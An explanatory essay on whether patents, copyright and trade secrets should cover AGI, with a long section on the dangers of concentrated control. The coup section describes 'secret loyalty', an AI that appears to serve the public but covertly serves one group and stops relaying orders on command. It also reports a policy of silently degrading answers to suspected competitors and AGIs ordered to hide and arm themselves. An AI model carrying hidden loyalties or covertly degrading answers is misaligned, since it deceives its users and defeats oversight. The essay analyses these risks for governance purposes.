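# Intellectual property and monopoly control of advanced AI: should patents and copyright apply to AGI?

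## What intellectual property is and which parts of an AI system it can cover

Intellectual property (IP) is a family of legal rights that let their holders stop other people from using an invention, a creative work or a piece of secret information. Any number of people can use the same formula at once, so keeping it to oneself requires either secrecy or legal protection. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, gives the usual reason for legal protection in *What is intellectual property?* (2020), which is that inventors and authors spend time and money on their work and need the chance of a fair return. While the right lasts, everyone else must get permission, which they may have to pay for, or go without.

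Companies that develop artificial intelligence hold rights of this kind over parts of their systems. These rights would matter more for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though the term has no agreed legal definition. If only one company could offer AGI, and it could lawfully stop everyone else from doing so, it would have an unusual amount of power. One possible remedy is a law under which patents, copyrights and trade secrets in AGI do not arise, or courts do not enforce them.

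### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

A patent protects an invention, which may be a device, a material or a way of doing something. The inventor applies to a national patent office, where examiners check that the invention is useful, new and not obvious to someone with average knowledge of the field. According to *Patents*, by the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), the owner may stop others from making, using, selling or importing the invention in the United States for 20 years from the filing date, as long as the owner keeps paying maintenance fees. The right also ends early if a court finds that the invention was not new.

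A patent can bind even someone who came up with the same invention independently and had never heard of the patent. In exchange for this protection, the owner must publish the invention in enough detail for a competent reader to reproduce it, so rivals can learn from it long before they are allowed to use it. WIPO notes that an owner may leave the invention unused and still prevent competitors from using it.

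Copyright protects original works of authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright in General* lists computer software among them, along with novels and songs. Protection begins automatically when the author writes the work down or saves it, but the owner of a US work must register it before suing. The office's *How Long Does Copyright Protection Last?* gives the general term as the author's life plus 70 years. For a work made for hire, which usually includes what employees write as part of their jobs, the term is 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. Software that a company's staff wrote in 2026 and never published would stay in copyright until 2146.

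Copyright lasts a very long time by computing standards, but it is narrow. It covers how an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Ideas, Methods, or Systems* lists formulas and algorithms among the things copyright does not cover. A rival who learns what a program does may write a new program that does the same thing.

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep from others. The owner does not have to register it. The USPTO's *Intellectual Property Toolkit* gives the example of the Coca-Cola formula, which dates from 1886 and was kept in an Atlanta bank vault for 86 years. Protection can last indefinitely, but it can also end quickly. If the information becomes common knowledge or the owner becomes careless with it, protection ends and no court can restore it.

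While the secret lasts, the law forbids certain ways of obtaining it. The US federal statute, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. A person who uses the secret knowing that someone else obtained it in one of these ways is also liable. The statute expressly permits independent derivation and reverse engineering, which means working backwards from a lawfully obtained product to find out how its makers built it. Trade secret law differs most from patent law here, because a company that keeps its method secret has no claim against a competitor who discovers the method unaided.

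Companies also use contracts for much the same purpose, although a contract is not IP. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, whereas a patent applies to everyone in the country. In practice, owners rely heavily on contracts to keep information secret, and the USPTO lists confidentiality agreements with staff and outside parties among the reasonable steps they can take. AI companies also set terms of use, which customers accept before using a model.

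### One model, part by part

Suppose a company called Ostler builds a large language model and sells access to it over the internet. The model has several parts, and the law treats them differently.

Ostler begins by collecting training data such as web pages, books and computer programs, nearly all of them made by other people. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) points out that copyright often covers the individual items in a training set, so at this stage copyright hinders Ostler more than it helps. Ostler may still own rights in the collection as a whole, since the law can treat a training set as a database or a collective work. This protection requires the selection and arrangement to be an intellectual creation. A carefully chosen library might qualify, but a bulk download of the web probably would not. Either way, Ostler can keep its rules for selecting and cleaning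 the data secret.

Ostler has copyright in the code that implements its algorithms, but copyright does not cover the mathematical procedures themselves. If its engineers found a training method that needed half the usual computing power, Ostler could try to patent it. The company would have to disclose the method and get past the rule, common to many countries, that mathematical methods are not patentable. It would also need protection in every country where it feared competition, though an international treaty would let it start with one application for more than 150 states.

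Ostler could instead keep the method secret and rely on trade secret law. Competitors would learn nothing from Ostler, but any that discovered the method independently could use it freely. Employees who know the method may also leave. The USPTO's *Trade secrets* describes a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, under which a court can bar a former employee from working for a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead them to disclose the old employer's secrets.

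Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are the part of an AI system most worth stealing, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. They are also the part that copyright is least certain to cover. US copyright requires a human author, and Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights may not have one, because the process that produces them is largely automatic and partly random. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* says it is still an open question whether developers become the authors of the weights by choosing the data, algorithms and settings.

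If the weights amount to a compressed copy of the training set, the copyrights in that set also extend to the weights. A novelist whose book Ostler used might then have a claim on the weights even if Ostler had none.

Trade secret law fits the weights much better, as long as Ostler keeps the file on its own machines and only lets customers send questions to the system. If Ostler publishes the file, making the system an open-weight model, it loses trade secret protection and has only its doubtful copyright and whatever contract came with the download.

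The model runs on computing hardware, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Patents and trade secrets cover the design and manufacture of chips, but those rights generally belong to the chip makers. A competitor can't use Ostler's machines because Ostler owns or rents them, and the cost keeps it from buying its own. If a legislature abolished all IP, the competitor could lawfully copy any of Ostler's code it could obtain, but it would still have no data centre to run it in.

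Finally, intellectual property might cover the outputs, meaning the text, code and designs that the model produces for customers. Henderson and Lemley report that the Copyright Office has found that much purely AI-generated material lacks the human authorship that copyright requires. Patents raise a similar difficulty. Under the USPTO's position as they described it in 2024, a person who built or trained a system to solve a specific problem might count as the inventor of its output, but merely owning or overseeing the system was not enough. A company that makes a general-purpose model could well fail that test. This matters a good deal for AGI, because its value would lie largely in what it invents.

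Outputs also give competitors a way around the secrecy of the weights. A competitor can ask Ostler's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Since copyright in the answers is doubtful, Ostler would probably ban distillation in its terms of use. Those terms bind only customers who accepted them, not a stranger who finds the answers posted on a website. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such restrictions are enforceable even against customers. A law that removed IP protection but left contracts alone would not affect the ban.

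### Where the question came from

The literature on IP and control of advanced AI is thin. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020), an early paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, described companies that patented heavily while giving much of their research away. Calvin and Leung thought changes in IP law could alter the course of AI, as US court decisions on patents had altered biotechnology in the 1990s, when firms gained both more investment and more reason for secrecy. They did not explicitly investigate trade secrets because information about them is so hard to obtain, although trade secrecy is the IP right that best fits a present-day developer's model weights.

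WillPearson (2024) posted *Intellectual property of AI and existential risk in general?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose members often debate existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The post asked whether anyone was working on good IP law for technologies that can cause or prevent catastrophes. WillPearson thought tight IP reduces the number of people who have to agree before anyone can control a dangerous technology, but can also create bottlenecks for technologies that would reduce the danger. Two of the three people who replied were unsure what the question meant. The third, who reported doing AI risk work for clients, wrote that tight IP usually harms risk reduction. This person recalled seeing it become a major issue in court when someone tried to make a company show or reduce its risks, but didn't name a case.

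On 11 April 2025, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey posted "delete all IP law" on the platform, by then renamed X, and its owner, Elon Musk, replied "I agree". *Jack Dorsey Says Intellectual Property Law Shouldn't Exist, and Elon Musk Agrees* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Musk replied an hour later and that the exchange drew more than 10 million views within three days. Ed Newton-Rex, whose non-profit certifies AI companies that respect creators' rights in training, called it "all-out war on creators" (Advanced Television, *Dorsey, Musk*, 2025).

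The slogan carried more weight because Musk then had a prominent role in the Trump administration, as ABA Journal's *Why Musk and Dorsey want to 'delete all IP law'* pointed out. In the article, law professor Tiffany Li called the idea "a bit ridiculous" because the US Constitution empowers Congress to grant patents and copyrights. She agreed that the law may be too strict in places, but she objected to weakening it because creators would lose income and might create less, and other countries might stop enforcing American companies' rights in return.

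The dispute over the two posts was mostly about copyright in training data. Such copyright restricts AI companies, including Musk's own, which makes the chatbot Grok. The dispute barely touched on monopoly over AGI. But "all IP law", taken literally, also includes the rights that AI companies hold against one another.

### Three separate claims

An argument for exempting AGI from IP has to combine three claims. The first is that IP lets a developer exclude rivals. The second is that this exclusion concentrates control of AGI in a few companies or states. The third is that concentrated control is unsafe even if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its controller intends, whether or not the controller's aims are good. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

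Suppose Ostler's IP lets it exclude rivals, in the sense that courts will punish anyone who takes its weights. Control of AGI could still be widely spread, because neither copyright nor trade secret law forbids independent work, and five other companies might have trained equally capable models. Control could also be highly concentrated even if Ostler's rights were worthless in court, because Ostler might be the only company able to pay for the data centres. In that case, repealing its IP would change very little.

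Whether concentrated control is dangerous is also a separate question. A single company with an obedient AGI might threaten everyone else whether it owed its position to patents, secrecy or money. Someone could also accept that IP excludes rivals and that this exclusion concentrates control, but still welcome the result for WillPearson's reason, that fewer parties can reach an agreement more easily. Removing IP protection would make people safer only if both of those claims are true, concentrated control is dangerous, and IP accounts for enough of the exclusion that rivals could enter without it.

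## The argument that concentrated control is dangerous even if AI is aligned

Much of the writing about AI risk concerns systems that act against their builders' wishes. But even if an AGI reliably does what its controller intends, everyone else may have reason to fear the controller.

### The premises

An obedient system is useful to whoever gives the orders, whatever the orders are. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, an online essay on AI safety strategy, argues that any method for directing an AGI towards the flourishing of all thinking beings would also work for any other goal.

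Developers might try to avoid this by giving the system good values of its own, so that it refuses wicked orders. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Seth Herd doubts that the first AGIs will work this way, for two reasons. The people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole, and a system that takes orders is probably easier to build and to correct after a mistake. One commenter replied that a system good at following instructions could follow the instruction to do the right thing. But somebody in control of the system would have to give that instruction and not withdraw it.

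Rulers and companies have so far depended on other people. A president who wants to shut down parliament needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to obey it. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and the economy, give two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can remove those in power by voting or threatening revolt. On a small scale, Silicon Valley companies offer their engineers free meals and laundry because engineers could otherwise leave for a competitor. Drago and Laine grant that culture and institutions matter too, but expect incentives to shape societies more in the long run.

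AGI could supply much of this cooperation. It could write a company's software or handle a ministry's paperwork, and an obedient copy would not strike, resign or talk to a journalist. Soldiers are harder to replace because a ruler would also need robots or drones, and Drago and Laine expect capable robots to arrive later than AGI. Office workers could therefore lose their leverage years before soldiers do.

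Anyone who controlled such a system alone would escape a check that limited earlier rulers, though a rival with a comparable system might be able to resist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even sole control does not by itself show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence would become harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail. The three main explanations are a coup, a gradual loss of citizens' bargaining power, and the permanent rule of one group or its values.

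### Seizure of power

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to take over a country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of positions, summarises one of these routes, secret loyalty, in which someone builds an AI system that appears to serve the law and the public but covertly advances the interests of one person or group. Government officials or a foreign power could do this, but the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI projects, especially if they have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal only to them.

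The chief executive of Ostler, the imaginary company that sells access to its language model, would find secret loyalty hard to arrange today. Researchers would have to train the hidden behaviour, testers would have to approve the model, and security staff would have to ignore it. Any of them could refuse or tell the police. If AI systems that answer to the chief executive did all of this work, no employee would be in a position to do either.

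Ostler could then sell the model to the army, the tax office and the television stations. It might work properly for years, then stop passing on the government's orders when the chief executive told it to. The chief executive would not need to recruit conspirators one at a time, because a whole AI workforce can descend from a few compromised systems. Customers would also have trouble detecting the hidden loyalty in advance, because Ostler keeps the weights secret and inspectors might not recognise the loyalty even with access to them.

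A coup could also happen openly, for example if a head of state who already commanded an automated army ordered it to ignore an election result. Drago and Laine think automation could make such a coup easier or harder. An automated army needs fewer people to go along with an order, but its designers can also write permissions into the code, such as requiring the legislature's approval before any deployment at home, and code may constrain a commander more than custom does. Drago and Laine don't know which effect would be stronger. Much would depend on who wrote the permissions and who could change them.

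*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure over the longer term. One reason is that autonomous AI agents may break the law or work against the regime, but if alignment had succeeded, the agents would do as the regime wished. The other reason is that automation would leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. This could happen even with perfectly obedient AI, but angry citizens threaten a ruler only while they can still withhold something the ruler needs or overcome the ruler's forces.

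A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who seize power with AI have to trust it, because they can't easily use humans to supervise it at the same time. If the AI were less reliably aligned than they believed, their coup could hand power to it. That risk gives careful plotters a reason to hesitate, but it also means a coup by people who ignore it could do even more damage.

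This argument is about systems that do not yet exist. The scenario is most convincing for a company's own staff, because AGI could by definition do their work. It is less convincing for armies, because the plotter would also need machines that can fight.

### Loss of citizens' bargaining power

Citizens could also lose power without anyone plotting against them. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue has little financial reason to educate its people, since it does not need to tax their wages.

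In this account, companies first stop hiring junior staff because AI does the work more cheaply, and later dismiss more senior people. Wages and income tax shrink, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and their corporate customers. Spending on schools no longer increases tax revenue. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state has lost its economic reason to pay for them. Without wages, people find it harder to support themselves or finance a campaign for better treatment.

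Drago and Laine propose a rough test of whether this is happening. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied on average 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other countries began to draw a share similar to those oil shares from AI companies, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

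The historical evidence for the analogy is mixed. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The World Bank, which Drago and Laine quote on the country's poverty, also blames a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, offer a closer comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, most people stayed in abject poverty, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

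Resource income doesn't seem to determine how a ruler treats the population. Eibl and Hertog find that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers, including Oman's, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect nearly all serious opposition and might use drones to defeat an uprising. They add that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can take them back once the threat passes.

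Norway escaped the curse in a different way. It already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil, and its national fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This gives some reason for hope in countries where elections work well before AGI arrives.

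Other writers disagree about how far the comparison with the resource curse goes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts it and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, writes that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing. That is evidence against an economic version of the resource curse, but the intelligence curse depends more on the political version, in which governments neglect people they do not need.

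*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, gives the simpler answer that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The right to vote does not depend on having a job, so a majority without work could vote to tax the AI companies. Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary to prevent the curse, but they worry that a country that spent its AI revenue on its citizens would fall behind rivals that spent theirs on more AI.

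We can't tell from any existing country who is right, because no country has ever had voters whose labour nobody needs, or a government that could do without them. Even Saudi Arabia gets a quarter of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs people to run its hospitals and police its streets.

One LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that an AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerously capable, and that humans would lose control of it before unemployment became the main problem. This objection depends on alignment not working in time. If alignment does work, the loss of bargaining power remains a problem.

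Twenty competing AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as one could, perhaps faster, because any employer that kept its human staff would lose business to employers that didn't. Breaking up a monopoly over AGI would help citizens only if they gained income, ownership or political influence from the change. Drago and Laine want people to have AI systems that answer to their individual users, which goes much further than competition among suppliers.

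### Lasting entrenchment

Powerful people eventually die, make mistakes or lose to someone new. Drago and Laine fear that AI would make losing to newcomers much rarer. Many people who changed the world started with little money and succeeded through unusual talent. The rich have always had difficulty buying such talent because it is hard to recognise and gifted people often care more about their own projects than about a salary. Once AI does better work than the best humans, anyone with enough money can run as many copies as they like. A venture capital fund might start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for human founders.

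Those who held the most capital when this happened would have a permanent advantage. In the mildest version, Drago and Laine imagine a much richer but more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone changes social position. A person's standing might depend on having had an uncle on OpenAI's technical staff. In a worse version, AI trillionaires form an aristocracy with almost no limits on its power. Drago and Laine do not expect voters to undo this, because *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality they rely on, attributes all past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics.

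A sole controller could entrench values as well as wealth. The controller might order the AGI to enforce a religion, a constitution or a family's right to rule, and to keep enforcing it after the controller's death. Human successors reinterpret their instructions and sometimes abandon them, but an AGI that stayed obedient to its original orders would do neither, and it could train its replacements to obey them too.

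Concentrated control is dangerous even when the people who hold it have good intentions. A well-meaning European ruler in 1700 who could fix the law forever might have made slavery permanent, and people today presumably hold some views that their descendants will find as shocking. Societies correct such errors because later generations can overrule earlier ones. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* stresses that once alignment worked, one person or group could be choosing the future for everybody.

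This is the most speculative of the three dangers, because control would have to survive wars, rivalries and errors for generations, and the AGI would have to keep interpreting its orders as intended. Drago and Laine expect AI to advance gradually and several powers to have it, so they consider domination by one actor unlikely. They still object to relying on a single benevolent controller, because nobody could correct the arrangement if that controller or a successor turned out to be corrupt.

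### The case against spreading control

Herd argues that dividing control among many people, the obvious remedy for concentrated control, could also be fatal. If many people owned AGIs that take orders and can improve themselves, any owner could tell an AGI to hide, build robot factories in secret, make itself more intelligent and devise an attack that the others couldn't stop. Every owner would know that the others could do this.

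Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off cooperating. People who play such a game repeatedly can learn to cooperate because they can punish a betrayal in the next round, but here a successful first strike would leave no next round. The chance that at least one owner is reckless, cruel or frightened enough to strike also grows with the number of owners.

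The owner of the first AGI could prevent this by stopping anyone else from building one, which AI safety writers call a pivotal act. Herd thinks the first owner probably won't manage it, because an early AGI would have to rely on fairly conventional methods, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring everyone for new ones. The attempt could fail or provoke a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

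One commenter saw a contradiction, since an attack strong enough to win the contest would be a pivotal act. If the first attacker can win, the first owner can presumably stop the others from building AGI. Herd's scenario is still possible if the first owner hesitates or if attack becomes easier as AI improves, but it then depends much more on timing. Another commenter doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. A third noted that every owner would have superhuman advice, and that AGIs able to foresee a ruinous war would presumably warn their owners and look for a way to cooperate.

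Nuclear weapons are the nearest historical comparison. Herd observes that the world has survived the nuclear standoff so far, with only nine participants. A commenter replied that more participants might make deterrence stronger, because an aggressor would have to face everyone else. But deterrence works best against a government with territory to lose, and much less well against an attacker who can't be identified or who expects to die.

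After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity could probably survive for a while with a handful of very capable AIs controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely. Herd hoped those governments would see the danger, jointly stop further AGI development and share the benefits widely enough for others to accept the ban. Each extra controller would make such an agreement harder to reach and enforce.

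Regulators can visit five companies and monitor their data centres, but they can't visit everyone who has downloaded a file. But a small group may also find it easier to agree on terms that suit its members and harm everyone else, so whether easier agreement helps the public depends on who else has a say in the terms.

### Two defences of wider access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, believes that restricting access would produce the disaster it is meant to prevent. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) criticises a proposal to set safety standards for advanced models and perhaps license their development. Under such rules, insiders at a few companies would have the full model, including its weights, and could retrain it for any purpose, while the public would get a narrow service that the companies could limit or withdraw. Howard argues that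 if AI became powerful enough to justify strict licensing, this difference in power would be too large for a society to sustain.

Howard also doubts that the restriction would hold. People who wanted power would steal the weights, bribe or blackmail employees of the companies that held them, or seek senior jobs there. Others would pay to train their own models. Rich organisations and successful thieves would then have advanced AI, while law-abiding people went without it. Howard would rather let everyone have the models and regulate harmful uses. The great majority of people do not want to cause harm, so wide access would let more people look for threats and build defences.

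Rising costs have weakened part of this argument. Howard put the price of training a leading model at around $100 million in 2023, which many large companies could afford. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Models can still be stolen, but far fewer organisations can afford to train one.

Howard's confidence in defence is also more convincing in some fields than in others. When researchers find a flaw in widely used software, its makers can send a correction to millions of computers, but there is no equivalent for a new pathogen. Howard considers DNA printers, which might help someone produce a pathogen, and admits that securing them all would be a big job, though smaller and less intrusive than policing all the world's computers. The well-meaning majority would still need to act before a single attacker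 did.

Konwinski takes the risks of cyberattack and biological weapons more seriously but opposes leaving the decisions to a few companies. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* criticised a policy at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under which the company's product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski's deeper objection was that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. Konwinski considers many leaders of AI companies thoughtful but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system."

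Konwinski's remedy is a research commons that would give university and independent scientists large amounts of computing power and access to leading models. It would need public money, donations and help from companies. More researchers could then find mistakes in powerful systems without joining the firms that sell them. Konwinski accepts that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It might expose a dangerous product or a hidden loyalty, but it probably could not resist a company that used a more powerful AGI against everyone else.

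### One controller, five controllers and open access

Three hypothetical versions of the same world differ in who has AGI. In the first, only Ostler does. In the second, Ostler and four competitors have systems of about equal ability. In the third, Ostler has published its weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. In all three, the systems obey whoever runs them.

| Who has AGI | Seizure of power | Misuse by outsiders | Racing |
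|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | Greatest danger, with no equal rival to resist | Least danger, as long as nobody steals the weights | Fierce before one developer wins, weaker afterwards |
| Five controllers | Less danger if the others can resist, more if the first attacker wins | Moderate danger, with five sets of weights to protect | Continuous pressure to stay ahead |
| Open access | Less advantage from the model, but owners of the most computing power stay ahead | Greatest danger | Less reward for being first, though rivals may still race for hardware |

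Even if alignment is possible, a developer afraid of losing the race to build AGI may release a system before anyone has checked that it is aligned. The prospect of sole control gives every developer a stronger reason to hurry. Open access reduces the reward for winning, because competitors can soon use whatever the winner publishes, but it may also discourage companies from paying for the research.

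Seizure of power is harder to compare, because adding controllers raises the number of people who might attempt it but may also lower each attempt's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that each controller has a 1% chance of trying to seize power in any given year, independently of the others. If Ostler alone has AGI and its attempts succeed 90% of the time, the yearly risk of a successful takeover is 0.9%. With five controllers, the chance that at least one will try is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, so five are safer than one only if each attempt has less than about an 18% chance of success. For a thousand controllers to be safer than one, fewer than one attempt in a thousand could succeed.

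Herd and Howard disagree mostly about that chance of success. If the first determined attacker nearly always wins, as Herd fears, every new controller adds danger. If many people with comparable AI can stop an attacker, as Howard expects, wider access could make everyone safer.

The calculation omits factors that would change the answer. A monopoly might attract people who want power, which would raise the 1% figure, while fear of retaliation might lower it for five controllers. The calculation also ignores the harm from failed attempts, since a terrorist who could never rule a country might still kill millions of people in it. Open access therefore looks worst if biological attacks are easy and defence is slow, even if it makes a lasting dictatorship less likely. Five controllers under outside supervision may be better than a monopoly or open access, but only if they don't attack one another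 or combine against the public.

### What follows for intellectual property

The argument gives good reason to distrust sole control of AGI, even by someone with admirable aims, but it does not show that control should spread as widely as possible. It applies regardless of how the controller gained sole control, so IP law matters here only if it is a substantial cause of the concentration.

The writers who warn about concentration put more weight on other causes than on IP. Konwinski points to the cost of training, scarce computing power and the movement of talented researchers into a few closed companies. Howard adds licensing rules and the advantage that companies gain by using one model to build the next. Drago and Laine emphasise capital. If these are the main causes, repealing IP protections would do little to reduce concentration.

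The remedy could also create a worse danger. Letting four competent rivals use Ostler's patented methods would move the world towards having five controllers. Forcing Ostler to publish its weights would give everyone access, and no court could recall the copies if someone used them to make a weapon. Removing trade secret protection without requiring publication might be worse than either. Ostler would stay dominant if it alone had enough computing power, and anyone who stole the weights would face less legal risk.

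## What statutes and court decisions give an AI developer

Intellectual property (IP) can concentrate control of AGI only to the extent that courts would enforce a developer's rights against its rivals. According to Chambers and Partners' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, the United States has no IP statute specific to AI, and general IP law applies separately to each part of an AI system. A developer such as Ostler would therefore have strong rights in some parts and hardly any in others.

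### Code, interfaces and data

Copyright protects Ostler's code, but competitors rarely need to copy it. Henderson and Lemley point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the software for running a model is fairly simple, and that a user can often run the same weights with a different program.

Customers connect their own software to Ostler's model through an application programming interface (API), which is a fixed set of commands. Copyright gives Ostler little control over those commands. Google copied the interface code for the programming language Java and wrote its own software behind that interface. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the US Supreme Court held that this copying was fair use, meaning that the law permits it without the owner's consent. A competitor could probably build a model that accepts Ostler's commands, and customers could then switch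 without rewriting their programs.

The EU adds a database right to the limited copyright in a collection of training data. This right depends on investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. A collection that cost a lot to assemble but involved no creative choices might therefore qualify for protection in the EU but not in the United States.

Secrecy is usually more useful to Ostler than a patent or copyright. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma observe that proprietary developers keep their data and training processes as trade secrets, while open projects that document their sources are easier for copyright owners to sue.

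### Patents on training methods

To be patented, an invention must be new, not obvious, and of a kind that patents can cover. Software often fails this last test, called eligibility.

The leading case is Alice v. CLS Bank (2014), about a computerised way of settling financial trades. Under the Supreme Court's approach, a judge first asks whether the patent claim (the sentence that defines what the owner may stop others from doing) is directed to an abstract idea, such as a formula or a business practice. If it is, the judge asks whether the claim amounts to significantly more than the idea itself. An instruction to carry out the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough.

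Machine learning consists largely of mathematics, so courts have often treated patent claims to it as abstract. In Recentive Analytics v. Fox (2025), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not eligible for a patent unless the claim improves the machine learning itself. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

Ex parte Desjardins, a September 2025 decision of the US patent office, concerned a method that improved machine learning itself. A model that learns a second task often gets worse at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied* explains that the application covered a method from the AI company DeepMind for learning one task after another. The method adjusts the model's parameters to improve performance on the new task while protecting performance on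 the old one.

The office's appeal board had rejected the claim as ineligible. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) reports that a panel including the office's new director, John Squires, then reopened the case on its own initiative and called the rejection "troubling". The panel agreed that the claim contained a mathematical concept but found that the claim as a whole improved how the model worked, because the model kept its earlier abilities and the system needed less storage and was less complex.

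The office made the decision a binding precedent for its staff in November. A month later, Kim (2025), a deputy commissioner, added it to the examiners' manual in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* and told examiners not to dismiss part of a claim as a generic computer component without considering whether that part solves a technical problem.

The applicants still did not get their patent, because the panel left a separate rejection for obviousness in place, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI*. In a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Squires’ Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025), the panel said that the tests of novelty, obviousness and disclosure were the proper tools for limiting the scope of patents. Courts don't have to follow the patent office's view, so a judge applying *Alice* could still invalidate a patent that an examiner granted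 under *Desjardins*.

### Why nobody can patent AGI as such

Suppose Ostler applied for a patent on "a computer system that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person". Kim, drawing on earlier court decisions, tells examiners to ask whether a claim covers a particular way to achieve an outcome or merely the idea of the outcome. Ostler's claim would cover merely the idea, because it describes a result without saying how to reach it.

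The disclosure rule is a second obstacle. An application must enable a skilled reader to make everything the claim covers without undue experimentation. Ostler could describe the AGI it had built, but its claim would also cover systems that work on principles nobody has discovered yet.

Two decisions of the patent office's appeal board show how much detail it expects even for modest inventions. In Ex parte Allen, the board rejected claims because the application disclosed neither the algorithm nor how the system generated its scores. In Ex parte Kirti, it upheld claims because the application identified the type of model, its inputs and outputs during training, and the training method. Ostler would not avoid this requirement by using vaguer wording. If it claimed a "reasoning module", a court might limit the claim to the algorithm in the application, or hold it invalid if the application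 contained none.

Ostler could still patent a particular training method, but competitors could use a different one. The patent would give Ostler control over AGI only as long as nobody could build AGI without the step it covered. It would also be hard to enforce, because competitors train their models in private and Ostler might never learn which method they used.

European law reaches a similar result. The European Patent Convention, which also applies in the UK, excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", but an applicant can patent a technical invention that uses them.

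Many advances in AI don't suit patents. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, attributes most progress to better data, more computing power, management and accumulated know-how. An engineer who has learned from fifty failed training runs which settings to avoid has valuable knowledge that would be hard to describe as an invention.

### Model weights

Patents do not cover model weights, because a list of numbers fits none of the categories of invention in the US Patent Act. The case for copyright is better but still weak. By mid-2026, no US court had squarely held that copyright covers weights, according to Chambers and Partners.

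The main objection is the lack of a human author. The Copyright Office compares a person prompting an image generator to a client instructing an artist, since the client decides roughly what the picture should show but doesn't paint it. Henderson and Lemley apply this comparison to training. Ostler's engineers choose the data and can push the model towards certain political views or away from certain topics, but they don't choose the model's billions of individual values.

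Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation. Weights are a set of instructions for turning inputs into outputs, and people copy them for that function.

The contrary view compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros in which computers run ordinary programs. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), a federal appeals court held that copying object code infringes copyright even though people can't readily read it. Someone who downloads Ostler's weights likewise copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that weights, unlike object code, are not a computer's translation of text that someone wrote.

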